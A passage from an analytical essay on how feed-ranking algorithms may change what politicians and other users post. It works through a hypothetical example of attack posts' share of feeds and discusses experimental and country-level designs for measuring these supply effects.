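The second part, called interference, includes what a user's friends share after their own feeds change and what politicians and journalists write once a different kind of post gets attention.

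A hypothetical example shows how much an experiment on individual users could understate the effect of changing the ranking for everyone. Of every 100 political posts on a platform, 60 are attacks, and the ranker shows each attack 1.5 times as often as any other political post. Attacks then make up 90 / (90 + 40), or 69%, of the political posts in a feed. An experimenter gives one user a neutral ranking, and attacks fall to 60% of the political posts in that user's feed, a reduction of nine points. If the platform gave everyone the neutral ranking, attacks would lose their extra reach, and writers might cut them to 40 of every 100 political posts. Their share of the feed would then fall to 40%, a reduction of 29 points.

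In a commentary published in November 2026, Clementson argues that research on persuasion misses this second effect. Ranking spreads some messages further than others, the people who post learn what spreads, and the content available to everyone gradually changes. Clementson calls ranking a "selection environment" and argues that this is why the risks to the wider information system can be serious even though findings on short-term persuasion are mixed.

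The first step of this argument has good support, since the paired studies found that ranking gives angrier posts more exposure. In *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues found that Twitter users whose outraged tweets got more likes and reposts were more likely to express outrage later. This supports the learning step, but users would still get likes and reposts without a ranker. Stray and colleagues also cite Garz and Szucs's *Algorithmic Selection and Supply of Political News on Facebook* (2023) as an observed case of an algorithm changing what creators post.

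Other experiments test whether the posts people see change what they write. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic content, participants wrote less of it, which suggests that people imitate or answer what they see. In an eight-week experiment on Bluesky, participants with an engagement-based feed did not post significantly differently from the others. Neither experiment changed how many people saw the participants' own posts, so neither could test whether people write differently when a ranking algorithm shows certain kinds of posts to more people.

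There are good reasons for caution about the size of supply effects. Politicians attacked each other long before feeds existed, and attacks can bring donations and press coverage under any ranking. The word-count studies found an association between moral-emotional language and reposts when Twitter's feed was probably still mostly chronological. Short-term null results are compatible with large supply effects, as Clementson argues, but they are equally compatible with no supply effects at all. And if readers' attitudes barely respond to a moderate change in exposure, a change in supply must alter exposure by much more, or for much longer, to affect them. (It could still affect politics in other ways, for example by changing which politicians succeed.)

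The direction of the effect isn't certain either. A chronological feed rewards people for posting often. In the example above, if party accounts reacted by posting twice as many attacks, there would be 120 attacks for every 40 other posts, making attacks 75% of the political posts in the feed. That is a larger share than under the original ranking, even though an experiment on a single user would have found a reduction.

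Testing this requires a different kind of randomization. A platform could randomly choose which writers receive extra reach for hostile posts, then measure what they write over the following months. It could also change the ranking for whole communities whose members mostly read each other's posts, so that writers and their readers face the same rules. Either design would need the platform's cooperation, and the second would need many separate communities.

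A government could also create a test by changing the rules for a whole country. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, suggests that a move by Australia's government to make chronological feeds the default may serve as a trial for other markets. Researchers could compare what Australian politicians post before and after the change with what politicians in similar countries post. The evidence would still be weaker than an experiment's, because only one country would have changed its feeds, and an election or scandal there could also affect what politicians post. Many Australians might also switch back to the ranked feed if they were allowed to.
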